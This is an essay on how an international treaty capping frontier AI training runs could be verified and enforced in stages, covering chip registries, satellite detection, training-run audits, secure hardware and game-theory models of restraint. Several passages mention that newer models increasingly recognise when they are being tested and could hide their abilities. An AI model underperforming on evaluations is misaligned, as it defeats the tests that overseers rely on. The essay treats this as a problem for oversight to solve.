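If a treaty limited each training run to 10²⁶ FLOP, inspectors would need to know where every large group of chips is, how much those chips computed, and which computations belonged to the same model. The developer would want to protect its weights, data and methods, which a rival could copy. A government might also want to hide where its military and intelligence agencies do their computing.

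If the treaty requires a test before deployment, inspectors need access to the model and some assurance that the developer has not trained it to hide its abilities. They also have to confirm that the developer later deploys the same model they tested. Inspectors also need to keep the test questions secret, because a developer that knew them could train the model to pass.

Halting one type of development, such as research into better training algorithms, would require the most intrusive checks. Inspectors would have to read a laboratory's code, experiment records and research plans to decide whether any of them included prohibited research. They would see almost everything the laboratory does, including its lawful work.

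A state may believe that revealing the evidence needed to prove its compliance would make it less secure, a conflict that Harack and colleagues call the transparency-security tradeoff. The American negotiator Donald Mahley raised the same objection to visits under the biological weapons protocol. Narrower claims reduce the problem. For example, a developer might prove that a training run stayed below 10²⁶ FLOP without revealing the exact amount. But proving that no other run took place is much harder, because it requires accounting for every relevant chip.

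### Finding the chips

A chip registry would give each advanced chip an identifier at the factory and record its sales, movements and eventual destruction. This is practical because few companies make the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips. Inspectors could compare the registry with export and customs records. If a country imported far more chips than its declared data centres needed, it would have to explain the difference.

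A registry started now would miss the chips already sold. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but its catalogue of large data centres covers only 15 percent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of the others, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

A tenth of the missing chips, or 100,000, could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days if someone brought them together. This assumes that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 percent of the rated speed of Nvidia's H100.

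Chips could also help prove their location. A trusted server sends the chip a request to which only that chip can send the correct reply, and measures how long the reply takes. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. Ansari considers a software version feasible in the near term and cites an estimate of under $1 million for setting up and maintaining the servers over several years.

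Searching for undeclared sites by satellite requires no one's permission. The search relies mainly on spotting cooling equipment, which becomes less distinctive as sites get smaller. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's descriptions with the estimates they cite for the number of known data centres.

| H100 chips or equivalent | Power | Appearance from outside | Data centres at least this large |
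|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on such a small building | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Fits in a 12-metre container | 10,000 to 30,000 |

In one open study, software that examined satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Power records can add evidence, but factories and cryptocurrency mines also draw a steady 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a government hiding a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than public research suggests.

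### Checking what the chips have computed

Once inspectors know about a data centre, they can visit it, count the chips, examine the network and question the staff. Ansari rates such visits as usable today. But a visit does not show what the chips have computed in the past. Electricity use gives a rough estimate of the total amount of computation, but it does not distinguish a training run from a climate simulation.

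Software can analyze power, memory and network use for patterns that may distinguish AI training from other computing jobs. In cooperative tests it identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who try to mislead it. It would also raise false alarms about honest users. If a cloud provider runs 1,000 large jobs, of which 20 are AI training, and the software correctly classifies 95 percent of each kind, it will flag 19 training runs and 49 other jobs. Only 28 percent of its alarms will be correct.

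A more precise method would check the training record itself:

1. During training, the system regularly saves the model's weights and registers a hash of each copy. A hash is a short code calculated from data, and it changes if anyone alters the data.
2. Afterwards, the developer supplies the saved copies, the training data and the code. The hashes show whether these are the originals.
3. Inspectors choose some segments of the run at random, repeat them, and see whether each saved copy leads to the next.

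If a developer falsified 5 percent of the segments and inspectors repeated 50, the probability of finding at least one false segment would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 percent. This calculation assumes that a repeat always exposes a false segment, and it covers only the runs that the developer recorded. Inspectors would still have to account for the chips' remaining time. Ansari classifies these protocols as plausible research without a working prototype.

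The inspectors also need somewhere to repeat the work without exposing the developer's secrets. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together. The developer would send its data there, and only the result of the check would leave. To show that the data are genuine, equipment in the data centre where the model is trained could record hashes of all network traffic during training. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops a version that operates on the link between a data centre and the outside world.

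The alternative uses confidential computing, a feature of some existing chips that hides data even from the machine's owner and certifies which program ran. Lawfare reports that OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have piloted an approach that others could already apply at scale. This approach seems more realistic for testing models than for training them because, according to Ansari, current versions do not support workloads spread across many AI chips. Nvidia has suggested that it will add this support.

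### Hardware that reports or restricts use

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a case with a second processor. All data entering or leaving the chip would pass through this processor, which could count operations and sign a statement about them. The processors for many chips could combine their counts into one claim about a whole training run. Opening a case would erase the processor's signing key, so it could no longer sign valid statements.

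The same processor could enforce rules. It might block the chip from taking part in a large run without a licence from an agreed group of governments, or disable the chip if the owner did not install regular updates. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early versions to compromise on security.

Ansari cites an estimate that new functions inside chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough chips. Harack and colleagues add that nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so a Chinese inspector could not be sure that an American chip contained only the agreed functions. They prefer separate equipment that both countries can build or examine, and think deploying it might take as little as several months of focused work. They acknowledge many open questions about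 the cost and difficulty of doing this at scale, so several months looks like a best case.

A remote switch would also give whoever controls it power over other countries' computers. Ansari suggests the more modest goal of designing secure hardware so that tampering leaves evidence inspectors can find later.

The readiness ratings below mostly follow Ansari. Those for testing and whistleblowers reflect current practice.

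| Method | State in 2026 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, power and trade records | In use | Small or hidden sites |
| Data-centre visits | Usable now | Past computing |
| Whistleblower rewards and protection | In use in other fields | People who cannot or will not speak |
| Independent model testing | In use, mostly voluntary | Abilities that tests miss |
| Chip registry and software location checks | Near term | Chips already sold |
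| Confidential computing | On sale and piloted | Large clusters |
| Repeating parts of a training run | Research, no working prototype | Unrecorded runs |
| Chips that measure or restrict their own use | Design | Security, trust and years of replacement |
| Joint approval of runs by several governments | Concept | Who holds the keys |

### How a threshold ages

If better algorithms make training g times more efficient each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today will take 10²⁶/gᵗ FLOP after t years. The table also shows how long the training run would take on 1,000 chips at the speed assumed above. A site with that many chips is too small for satellites to recognise reliably.

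| Years from now | FLOP needed if g = 3 | Time on 1,000 chips | FLOP needed if g = 6 | Time on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 8 years | 10²⁶ | 8 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 32 months | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 16 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 11 months | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 80 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 107 days | 4.6 × 10²³ | 13 days |

Nobody knows the right value of g. A 2024 study by Epoch AI and others estimated that the computation needed for a given performance in language models had halved about every eight months since 2012. That is a factor of 2.8 a year, with a 95 percent interval of 1.8 to 5.3. At 1.8, the two-year figure would still be 3.1 × 10²⁵, eleven times the figure for a factor of six. The study measured performance by how well models predict text, and dangerous abilities may improve at a different rate. Some of the most important improvements help small and large training runs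 by different amounts, so a single rate may not fit both.

A fixed limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore allow more capable models every year. Governments could lower it, but they would then have to monitor more companies and smaller sites. A rule meant to cover only the largest models would apply to more developers as they use more computation, and some researchers have recommended raising the EU's threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. A treaty would therefore have to say whether its limit is meant to track the largest models or a fixed level of danger.

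Koopmanschap and Barten found that four existing proposals would ban training above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The strictest, a draft agreement by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would also require monitoring of runs above 10²² FLOP and groups of more than 16 H100 chips. Satellites could not find a group that small, so the rule would depend on chip records and informants.

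*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an expert panel revise the limit regularly. The panel would lower the limit if a model reached a given score on a broad set of tests with less computation than earlier models. The European Commission can already update the EU's threshold without a new law, much as parties to the ozone treaty can adjust their limits without ratification.

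### Why deployment is harder to check

Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips for weeks, but a company can run the finished model on far fewer. It can also copy the weights to another site, and internal use may leave no public trace. To be sure nobody was using an untested model, inspectors would have to monitor almost every relevant chip, including many at sites too small to find from outside.

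Testing a model is easier than confirming that a company is still running the version that was tested. Evaluators already get access to models, give them tasks and often train them further to bring out abilities that ordinary questions miss. They could also record a hash of a model's weights and later require proof from the company's chips that they are running the same model. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) notes that proprietary hardware and software make such proof difficult.

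Even with a good test result, evaluators cannot currently prove that a model lacks an ability, and newer models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Companies also change their products after release by adding tools or updating the weights, so a treaty would have to specify which changes require a new test.

Post-training makes verification harder because it can add abilities with much less computation than the original run. Ansari cites an estimate that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the computation used in pre-training. For a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, 1 percent is 10²⁴, which 1,000 chips could do in 29 days. Some developers now use much more computation for post-training, which would be easier to detect, but smaller modifications would remain hard to notice. Developers can also use a large model to train a smaller one, so the smaller model may be more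 capable than its training compute suggests. Inspectors would need to know which earlier models were used to make a model, as well as the details of its last training run.

With distributed training, a large training run may not need a large building. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across several continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models are small by frontier standards, and it is unclear whether the method can keep up with frontier models. If it does, inspectors will have to add up computation across many sites and rely more on chip records than on satellite images. Harack and colleagues assumed that distributed training would lose very little efficiency and still judged verification possible, but their system would then have to cover small data centres as well as large ones.

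### Halting a class of research

Limits on computation alone would not stop AI progress, because researchers could still improve algorithms and data. Scher therefore examined how governments could verify a ban on some kinds of research and listed 28 possible methods. Tracking computation would help inspectors much less with such a ban. Scher cites a study of two leading models, which found that developers could have worked out about half of the algorithmic innovations behind them with fewer than eight H100 chips, too few to detect reliably.

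Scher considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work the most promising ways to detect secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission offers a model for rewarding whistleblowers. It pays people who report financial crimes 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which Merrill Lynch paid $415 million for misusing customers' money and three informants received $83 million.

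An AI treaty would need secure channels for reports from abroad, and perhaps asylum for informants and their families. It could also give researchers a chance to speak to inspectors through regular interviews. These methods can take a long time to work, as they did with the Soviet biological weapons programme. A delay that long could make cheating worthwhile in the repeated game between two states.

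Declared laboratories would be easier to monitor. An AI system could read their code and experiment records and report only suspected violations, which would protect some commercial secrets. Inspectors would have to confirm that nobody could manipulate the system and that it saw all the code. They could also check large training runs for unfamiliar methods. A secret group might develop an idea on a few chips, but to make full use of it the group would probably want a large cluster, which inspectors can find.

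AI may soon do much of this research. A secret project now needs skilled people, and Scher estimates that tens of thousands of researchers have the relevant skills. Once AI systems can replace them, a project may need only chips and a capable model, and fewer people will be able to reveal it. But people may object less to close monitoring of an AI system than of a scientist. Scher also warns that governments could misuse these methods to suppress legitimate research or political opponents, and is uncertain how easy verification would be.

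### The sceptics' case

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so fixed thresholds are likely to fail. Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance, objects to the whole approach because he sees AI computing as ordinary distributed computing, which governments could control only by controlling computing in general. Ansari takes this objection seriously and thinks large training runs could become much harder to detect within a decade.

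AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* replies that simple methods would already help a great deal. Inspectors could read a company's digital records, work alongside its staff and examine its hardware, which would make an unapproved training run extremely difficult to hide. Harack and colleagues also argue that AI will still need computing hardware however algorithms change, so hardware controls should remain useful.

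These replies are convincing for known data centres whose owners admit inspectors, but weaker for hidden ones. In a comparison of eight proposals, Koopmanschap and Barten found more attention to misuse at monitored sites than to finding unmonitored ones. They expect detection of hidden sites to fail first as the threshold falls. Mueller's objection is therefore strongest against a ban on small experiments and matters less for a limit on the largest runs, which still need many specialised chips from a few suppliers.

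In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, a think tank. Even if chip companies began work on secure chips in January 2027, Ansari's figures imply that it would take until sometime between mid-2032 and early 2035 for enough of them to be in use. If algorithms became three times more efficient each year, a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train in 2027 would take about 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP by mid-2032. A hundred of today's chips could train it in ten weeks. Secure chips could report such a run even from a small site, but today's chips lack that capability.

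## Proposals for adding enforcement to frontier AI agreements in stages

Several proposals add duties in stages, because waiting for every verification tool would delay a treaty, and nobody could verify compliance with a treaty that relied on tools that do not work yet. The proposals differ on what should come first: a broad convention, a trigger for stricter rules, agreement on a halt, or a deal between the United States and China.

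### A convention with a timetable

Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, propose a framework convention on AI that any state could join. Without one, they think, the United States and its allies might write a treaty on model safety while China led a rival group that cared more about sharing AI's benefits. A single convention could cover both subjects in general terms and leave the details to protocols.

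Villalobos and Maas acknowledge that adding protocols to a framework convention is often slow. The Kyoto Protocol entered into force 11 years after the climate convention, and the first protocol to the biodiversity convention took ten years. The gap for ozone was only four months. They also cite the lawyer Nele Matz-Lück, who warns that states tend to choose a framework convention because they are deadlocked, so they will probably struggle to agree on the protocols too.

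They would therefore change the usual design in four ways:

- The convention would contain detailed duties wherever states already agree, and vague ones elsewhere. Negotiators did this in the Basel Convention on hazardous waste, which has detailed rules on transport but left liability to a protocol.
- It would list protocols that the parties must negotiate, perhaps by set dates.
- An international body would verify compliance from the start. If governments refused a full system, they could begin with a basic one that the conference of the parties could expand without a protocol.
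- Countries could make access to their markets depend on meeting safety standards, and access to some of AI's benefits depend on keeping to the treaty.

The last two changes address weaknesses that damaged earlier regimes. Set dates would help less, because states can fulfill a duty to negotiate by a deadline without reaching agreement, and negotiators have already missed a deadline for the pandemic treaty's annex. Detailed duties are the hardest part. Villalobos and Maas suggest banning very advanced systems that might be misaligned, meaning they pursue aims their developers did not intend. There is no accepted test for misalignment, so an inspector would not know how to apply the ban.

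In 2024 Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues proposed a similar convention, with a safety protocol that sorts AI systems by risk. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes the protocol's two upper limits. Only a joint international laboratory could develop a system whose risk exceeded the "tolerable" limit, and nobody could develop one that exceeded the "unacceptable" limit until adequate safety and control mechanisms existed.

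Limits written this early may turn out to be wrong. *Trust but Verify* (2026), by the research group GovAI, describes how a government that acts too soon may entrench rules that don't work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. GovAI sees laws such as California's SB 53 as a way to ease this dilemma, because companies' disclosures provide evidence for later rules. This is a good reason to start with reporting, provided the evidence arrives in time to prevent serious harm.

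### Duties that begin at a threshold

Scholefield and colleagues' own proposal is a treaty with a compute threshold. Above it, auditors would examine a developer's models, information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes could order a pause if it found the risks unacceptable. Because the pause is conditional, a government that thinks the danger is exaggerated could sign the treaty and expect never to face one.

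Governments would first have to agree on the compute threshold at which regulation starts. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set it anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. At the chip speed assumed earlier, 1,000 chips would reach the lower figure in 42 minutes and the higher one in 289 days. One proposal would have governments review the threshold at least once a year. Two other researchers think it may need revision every couple of months, which only a technical body could manage.

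Governments would also have to agree on what a test result means. Scholefield and colleagues summarise Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may not be dangerous, because it might answer questions about biology without being able to help an amateur make a weapon. Righetti would begin with evidence strong enough to persuade policymakers to stop, such as a randomised trial with amateurs, and work back to practical tests. Failing a test has become weaker evidence of safety, because newer models increasingly recognise tests and could hide what they can do.

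Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would instead make developers prove that a model is safe. Current tests seldom prove either safety or danger, so who has the burden of proof could decide most cases. Few developers could train above the threshold if they had to prove safety, and the institutes could rarely order a pause if they had to prove danger.

Any body with the power to order a pause could misuse that power. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Ball opposes licensing AI models the way the US Food and Drug Administration licenses drugs. He thinks that the risks are too varied for one agency, that both the industry and its opponents would pressure it, and that it would have too much power over a technology with uses everywhere.

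Ball was writing about national regulation, but voters would have even less control over an international body. Governments could reduce the danger by limiting the body to a few named risks and having different people write the thresholds, run the tests and decide on a pause. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, similarly recommends regulating only activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and avoiding an apparatus that could concentrate power in a few companies.

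### A halt as the final stage

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, because its researchers think building it with present methods could cause human extinction. MIRI's 2025 paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research until development could continue safely, which might take decades. People could keep using today's AI.

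MIRI's draft contains strict limits and enforcement from the outset, but MIRI offers it as an end goal and does not expect governments to adopt it soon. *An International Agreement* has an appendix on how to build up to it in stages. MIRI therefore disagrees with the other designers mainly about where the stages should lead.

Knowing the final goal helps negotiators see early what mechanisms they will need. In the preamble to MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, for example, the treaty's stability depends on the ability to verify every party's compliance. But a government that doesn't share MIRI's view of the danger might refuse even a modest first step if it led towards a decades-long halt. Ball's concern about concentrated power is also most serious with this proposal, because the coalition would have to control chips and research around the world and would keep ways to disrupt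 prohibited projects.

### Starting with narrow or bilateral steps

At the UN Security Council in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a gentler start with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also proposed systems for evaluating models and verifying what they can do (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026), and wanted international reporting of serious safety incidents (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*, 2026).

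CEPA's *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* argues that such an agreement would prohibit very little that the 1972 ban on biological weapons doesn't already. It could still be a useful first stage if governments developed common tests to apply it, because they could later use the same laboratories and procedures for other dangers.

War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) likewise treats the American-Chinese dialogue and incident channel as confidence-building measures. A larger step might be a warning agreement like the one considered in War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative*, under which each country must declare any training run above a compute threshold in advance and let the other monitor it. It would forbid secret runs above the threshold without limiting the size of declared ones. Both sides might accept it if neither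 expected a small lead to last. But if a large lead could bring a permanent advantage, the country in front would have no reason to join. Other countries with the relevant chips would eventually have to take part, since a developer could otherwise train there.

One objection is that rivals will refuse inspection. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. The numbers reflected how much uncertainty each government was willing to accept, not a scientific result, and the talks failed. *Proving the Negative* expects AI to make this problem worse. Better analysis would help inspectors detect violations, but it would also let them learn more secrets from the same data. If the host then restricted the data, opponents of the agreement could cite the remaining uncertainty and demand more access.

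*Kein Wille, keine Kontrolle*, an IPG-Journal article on AI weapons, treats political will as the greater obstacle. Under New START, the nuclear treaty that expired in February 2026, the American and Russian governments agreed to open only part of their arsenals to inspectors and to exchange certain data. Countries could similarly submit only the AI models most likely to be dangerous. That would make inspection easier to accept, but inspectors would learn nothing about a model that a government chose not to submit.

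### Whether each country gains by holding back

Governments might accept more inspection if they thought restraint served their own interests. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI development is the rational choice for both the United States and China.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a one-round prisoner's dilemma in which two countries sabotage each other, although cooperation would bring the most economic growth. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or pre-emptive strikes to the model makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes dangers that build up over time, such as misuse of AI or loss of control over it.

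A shared danger can reverse the result. Suppose, for example, that each country gets a payoff of 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Now suppose each country that races has an independent chance of causing a catastrophe that lowers both countries' payoffs by 20. The table shows the payoffs after subtracting the expected loss.

| What the two countries do | Payoff if the chance is 5 percent | Payoff if the chance is 15 percent |
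|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| One races, the other holds back: payoff to the racer | 4 | 2 |
| One races, the other holds back: payoff to the other | −1 | −3 |
| Both race | −0.95 | −4.55 |

Whatever the other does, each country does better by racing if the danger is 5 percent and by holding back if it is 15 percent. Martin and Kelly's conclusion is therefore much easier to defend if both governments believe that the danger is large. President Trump's remarks about winning the race suggest that he gives more weight to the prize than to the danger.

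RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* uses a repeated game that ends when one country develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. In this model, fear of catastrophe deters some cheating, but a country that mainly wants to develop AGI first complies only if it expects its rival to detect cheating. RAND concludes that governments need domestic oversight before they can make credible promises to one another, because a state that cannot see what its own AI companies are doing cannot prove to a rival that they are complying.

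In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that governments can constrain both development and deployment in ways that others can independently verify, report and audit. If they are right, restraint would not have to depend on fear alone. For now, their claim is most convincing for declared data centres and for models that developers hand over.

### Whether a shared goal is enough to begin

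David Manheim thinks governments can agree on an aim first and settle the details later, an approach that would suit a staged treaty. For AI, he proposes the aim that nobody builds superintelligence until they are sure it is safe. If a company found a way around a rule, the parties could tell it to stop and then change the rule.

The case histories support only part of Manheim's argument. Governments can start before they know the details, as they did with ozone. But full agreement on the goal is not always necessary, since four of the eight regimes that gained lasting enforcement mechanisms began with only partial agreement. It is also not sufficient, as the biological weapons convention shows.

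Governments also haven't agreed on the aim he proposes. The United States and China both say that AI should remain under human control, which is much vaguer than a promise not to build superintelligence.

Manheim's comparison with nuclear weapons has limits too. A Foreign Affairs essay that Minval Politika republished in Russian points out that governments built nuclear weapons and kept them under tight control, while private companies build most advanced AI and sell it throughout the economy. People have also seen nuclear weapons destroy cities, while AI has not yet caused comparable harm. Governments that agreed on Manheim's aim would still have to impose it on companies with a strong commercial reason to resist.

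### From a meeting to a limit: an illustration

The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models asks UN members to explore an institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). The sequence below, which no government has proposed, shows one way governments could build on that idea.

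Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* lists an informal UN meeting on 15 December 2026 and the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance in May 2027. PYMNTS reports that an AI summit will follow in Geneva in June and that more than 30 leaders now endorse the Call. The Call's supporters could use the summit to adopt a joint decision that takes effect without ratification.

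| | Stage 1: meet | Stage 2: check | Stage 3: limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Non-binding joint decision | Framework convention and national laws | Protocol |
| Who reports | Developers that agree to take part | All developers above the compute threshold | The same developers and large chip owners |
| Who checks | Two foreign institutes, by invitation | Two foreign institutes, by right | Institutes and data-centre inspectors |
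| Response to a breach | Published finding | Loss of shared warnings and trusted access to models | Loss of markets and new chips |
| What starts the next stage | First confirmed crossing, or a review in June 2028 | Successful American-Chinese trial of inspections | |

The testing institutes would draft the capability threshold, and the governments would adopt it. The threshold might be breaking into a standard simulated company network, without human help, in at least 5 of 20 attempts. A model with a true success rate of 40 percent would cross it in about 95 percent of 20-attempt tests, and one with a rate of 10 percent in about 4 percent. Developers would have to report every test, because running three and submitting only the lowest score would raise the stronger model's chance of staying below the threshold from about 5 percent to about 15 percent.

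A second rule would determine which models need the test. It could cover any model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and any model derived from one. Biometric Update points out that the serious incidents of 2026 happened during testing, so developers would have to run this test in isolation before giving a model internet access or letting staff use it.

Suppose a model succeeds in 8 of 20 attempts in October 2027. The developer tells its government within 15 days, California's deadline for reporting critical safety incidents. The government informs the secretariat within another three days. If the developer hides the result, employees can report it through a confidential channel.

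Two institutes from other countries, chosen by lot, then have three weeks to repeat the test at the developer's site. They also record a hash of the model's weights. If they confirm the result, the states meet within ten days, at most 49 days after the original test. The states could recommend stronger security, restricted access or a delay before release.

A developer would commit a breach by hiding a result, refusing the second test or releasing the model before the meeting. Crossing the threshold would not itself be a breach, because penalizing it would give developers a reason to avoid testing. A panel would decide by majority whether a breach had occurred, and the developer's government would not have a vote. In stage 1 the panel could only publish its finding. In stage 2 member governments could also withhold benefits, and in stage 3 they could restrict trade.

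Stage 1 has a large gap because it depends on developers' cooperation. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that Google and Meta, for example, had not signed the Paris text. If a developer refused to take part, the institutes could test its model only after release. Stage 2 would close the gap only in countries that passed the necessary laws.

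The first confirmed crossing would move the parties to stage 2. If none occurred by June 2028, they would review the arrangement anyway. Countries could pass national laws first and agree to apply the convention provisionally before it entered into force. Stage 3 would need a political decision as well as working technology, so its trigger would be a trial in which American and Chinese inspectors test the checks at each other's data centres.

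A disaster might force governments to act sooner than this schedule assumes. In Shapira's *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who run the consultancy Gladstone AI, predict that an AI incident that killed many people would lead Trump and Xi to negotiate directly. They rule out a treaty because the US Senate would have to approve it. But they say the United States could not yet confirm that China had paused. Leaders would therefore benefit from tests and inspectors prepared in earlier stages. Leaders should not count on a crisis to produce agreement, because sudden events also occurred in three of the four regimes that failed to gain lasting machinery.

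### What could keep the stages moving

Stage 1 could also become an excuse to go no further. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, law professor Florian Martin-Bariteau says that he has nothing against the content of the Paris text, but that it will never work without regulators to follow it up. A meeting of states that produced only another statement would have the same weakness.

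A review with a fixed date helps if members lose something by failing to agree. For example, the joint decision could end the sharing of vulnerability warnings and test results in June 2028 unless members had begun to adopt stage 2. A stronger version would bring stage 2 into effect automatically unless three-quarters of members objected, but governments that feared the later stages might then refuse to join.

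The parties could put the test tasks and compute figures in a technical annex that a two-thirds majority can change without ratification, as parties to the Montreal Protocol can do with its limits on ozone-depleting substances. This would make mistakes in the first numbers easier to correct. To reassure members, the convention could forbid the annex from adding new duties and prevent any single revision from lowering the compute threshold by more than a factor of ten.

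Benefits give members a reason to stay if other members can withhold them. A public test report gives a government no reason to comply, because anyone can read it. Early warnings about software vulnerabilities, help with testing, and access to advanced models for cyber defence would work better. Members with large markets could also admit only models that had passed the common tests.

Chips provide leverage over countries that stay out of an agreement. On 16 November 2026, the United States, the United Arab Emirates and eight other countries signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains and sensitive technologies, according to The National's *AI needs more than market forces to keep it safe* (2026). A group of suppliers could go further and sell advanced chips only to buyers that accept monitoring.

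In the pollution example with twenty countries, such a penalty must exceed 3.5 units. Each country gives up 4.5 units to take part and gets 1 back from its own effort, so it is 3.5 better off staying out. If members can impose a loss of more than 3.5 on every outsider without losing anything themselves, each outsider gains by joining, and the treaty no longer stops at five members.

For AI, this leverage would work best on countries that buy chips and are unlikely ever to make their own. It could not force the United States to join, because American companies design most of the leading chips. China, which already suspects that American safety rules are a way to hold it back, might respond by speeding up its own chip production. Chip controls could therefore help bring other countries into an agreement between the United States and China, but they would be a poor way to get those two countries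 to agree.

### Whether stages can keep up with AI

AI may change too much while governments negotiate. One measure of its progress is the task horizon, the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate, counted in the time a skilled person would need. In May 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, that the horizon was doubling about every four months. Fist and colleagues give longer doubling times of seven months for software development and five for cybersecurity. The table shows how much the horizon would grow during the seven weeks of the illustration and during two fairly quick negotiations.

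| Step | Time | Growth if the horizon doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test to meeting of states, in the illustration | 49 days | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |
| Vienna Convention to Montreal Protocol | 2.5 years | 20 times | 180 times |
| Agreement on verifying the limit on nuclear tests | 4 years | 120 times | 4,100 times |

METR, which developed the measure, considers its current tests unreliable above 16 hours. Growth from 16 hours by a factor of 20 would mean tasks of about two working months, and by a factor of 180, nearly a year and a half. The trend may not continue, and longer tasks are not necessarily more dangerous. But a rule written for systems that handle 16-hour tasks could easily be obsolete before it took effect. Projecting the trend over 11 years, the time between the climate convention and Kyoto, would be meaningless.

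Verification also deters cheating less as AGI seems closer, according to RAND, because less time remains to punish a cheater. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, if the payoff for defecting against a cooperator is T = 5 and each round counts for d = 0.9 of the one before, punishment can still deter cheating when discovery takes up to six rounds.

Suppose that AGI has a probability h of arriving after each round, and that what happens afterwards doesn't depend on who complied. The next round then counts for only d(1 − h) times as much as the current one. If h is 20 percent, this factor is 0.72, and discovery can take at most two rounds. If h is 50 percent, it is 0.45, and even discovery after a single round comes too late.

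RAND therefore recommends preparing measures that link a country's position after AGI to its conduct beforehand. For instance, governments could promise to share important benefits only with states that had complied. A country with a decisive lead might break that promise, so RAND wants such measures in place early, while the threat of detection and punishment can still support them.

Some preparation can also start without a treaty. Fist and colleagues want governments to specify in advance when automated AI research would pose severe risks, in case pacing becomes necessary. If a threshold was exceeded, governments would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or wider use of existing AI. Fist and colleagues recommend developing verification technology now, but are unsure whether the benefits of pacing would outweigh the harm from badly designed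 regulation.

The other way to narrow the gap is to slow AI while the talks continue. Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests for 19 months before the two sides had agreed on verification. A similar temporary limit on the largest training runs, perhaps for one year, would be a smaller commitment for sceptical governments than MIRI's halt. But whoever expected to lead with the next model would find it hardest to accept, and inspectors would have to check compliance with the methods they already have.
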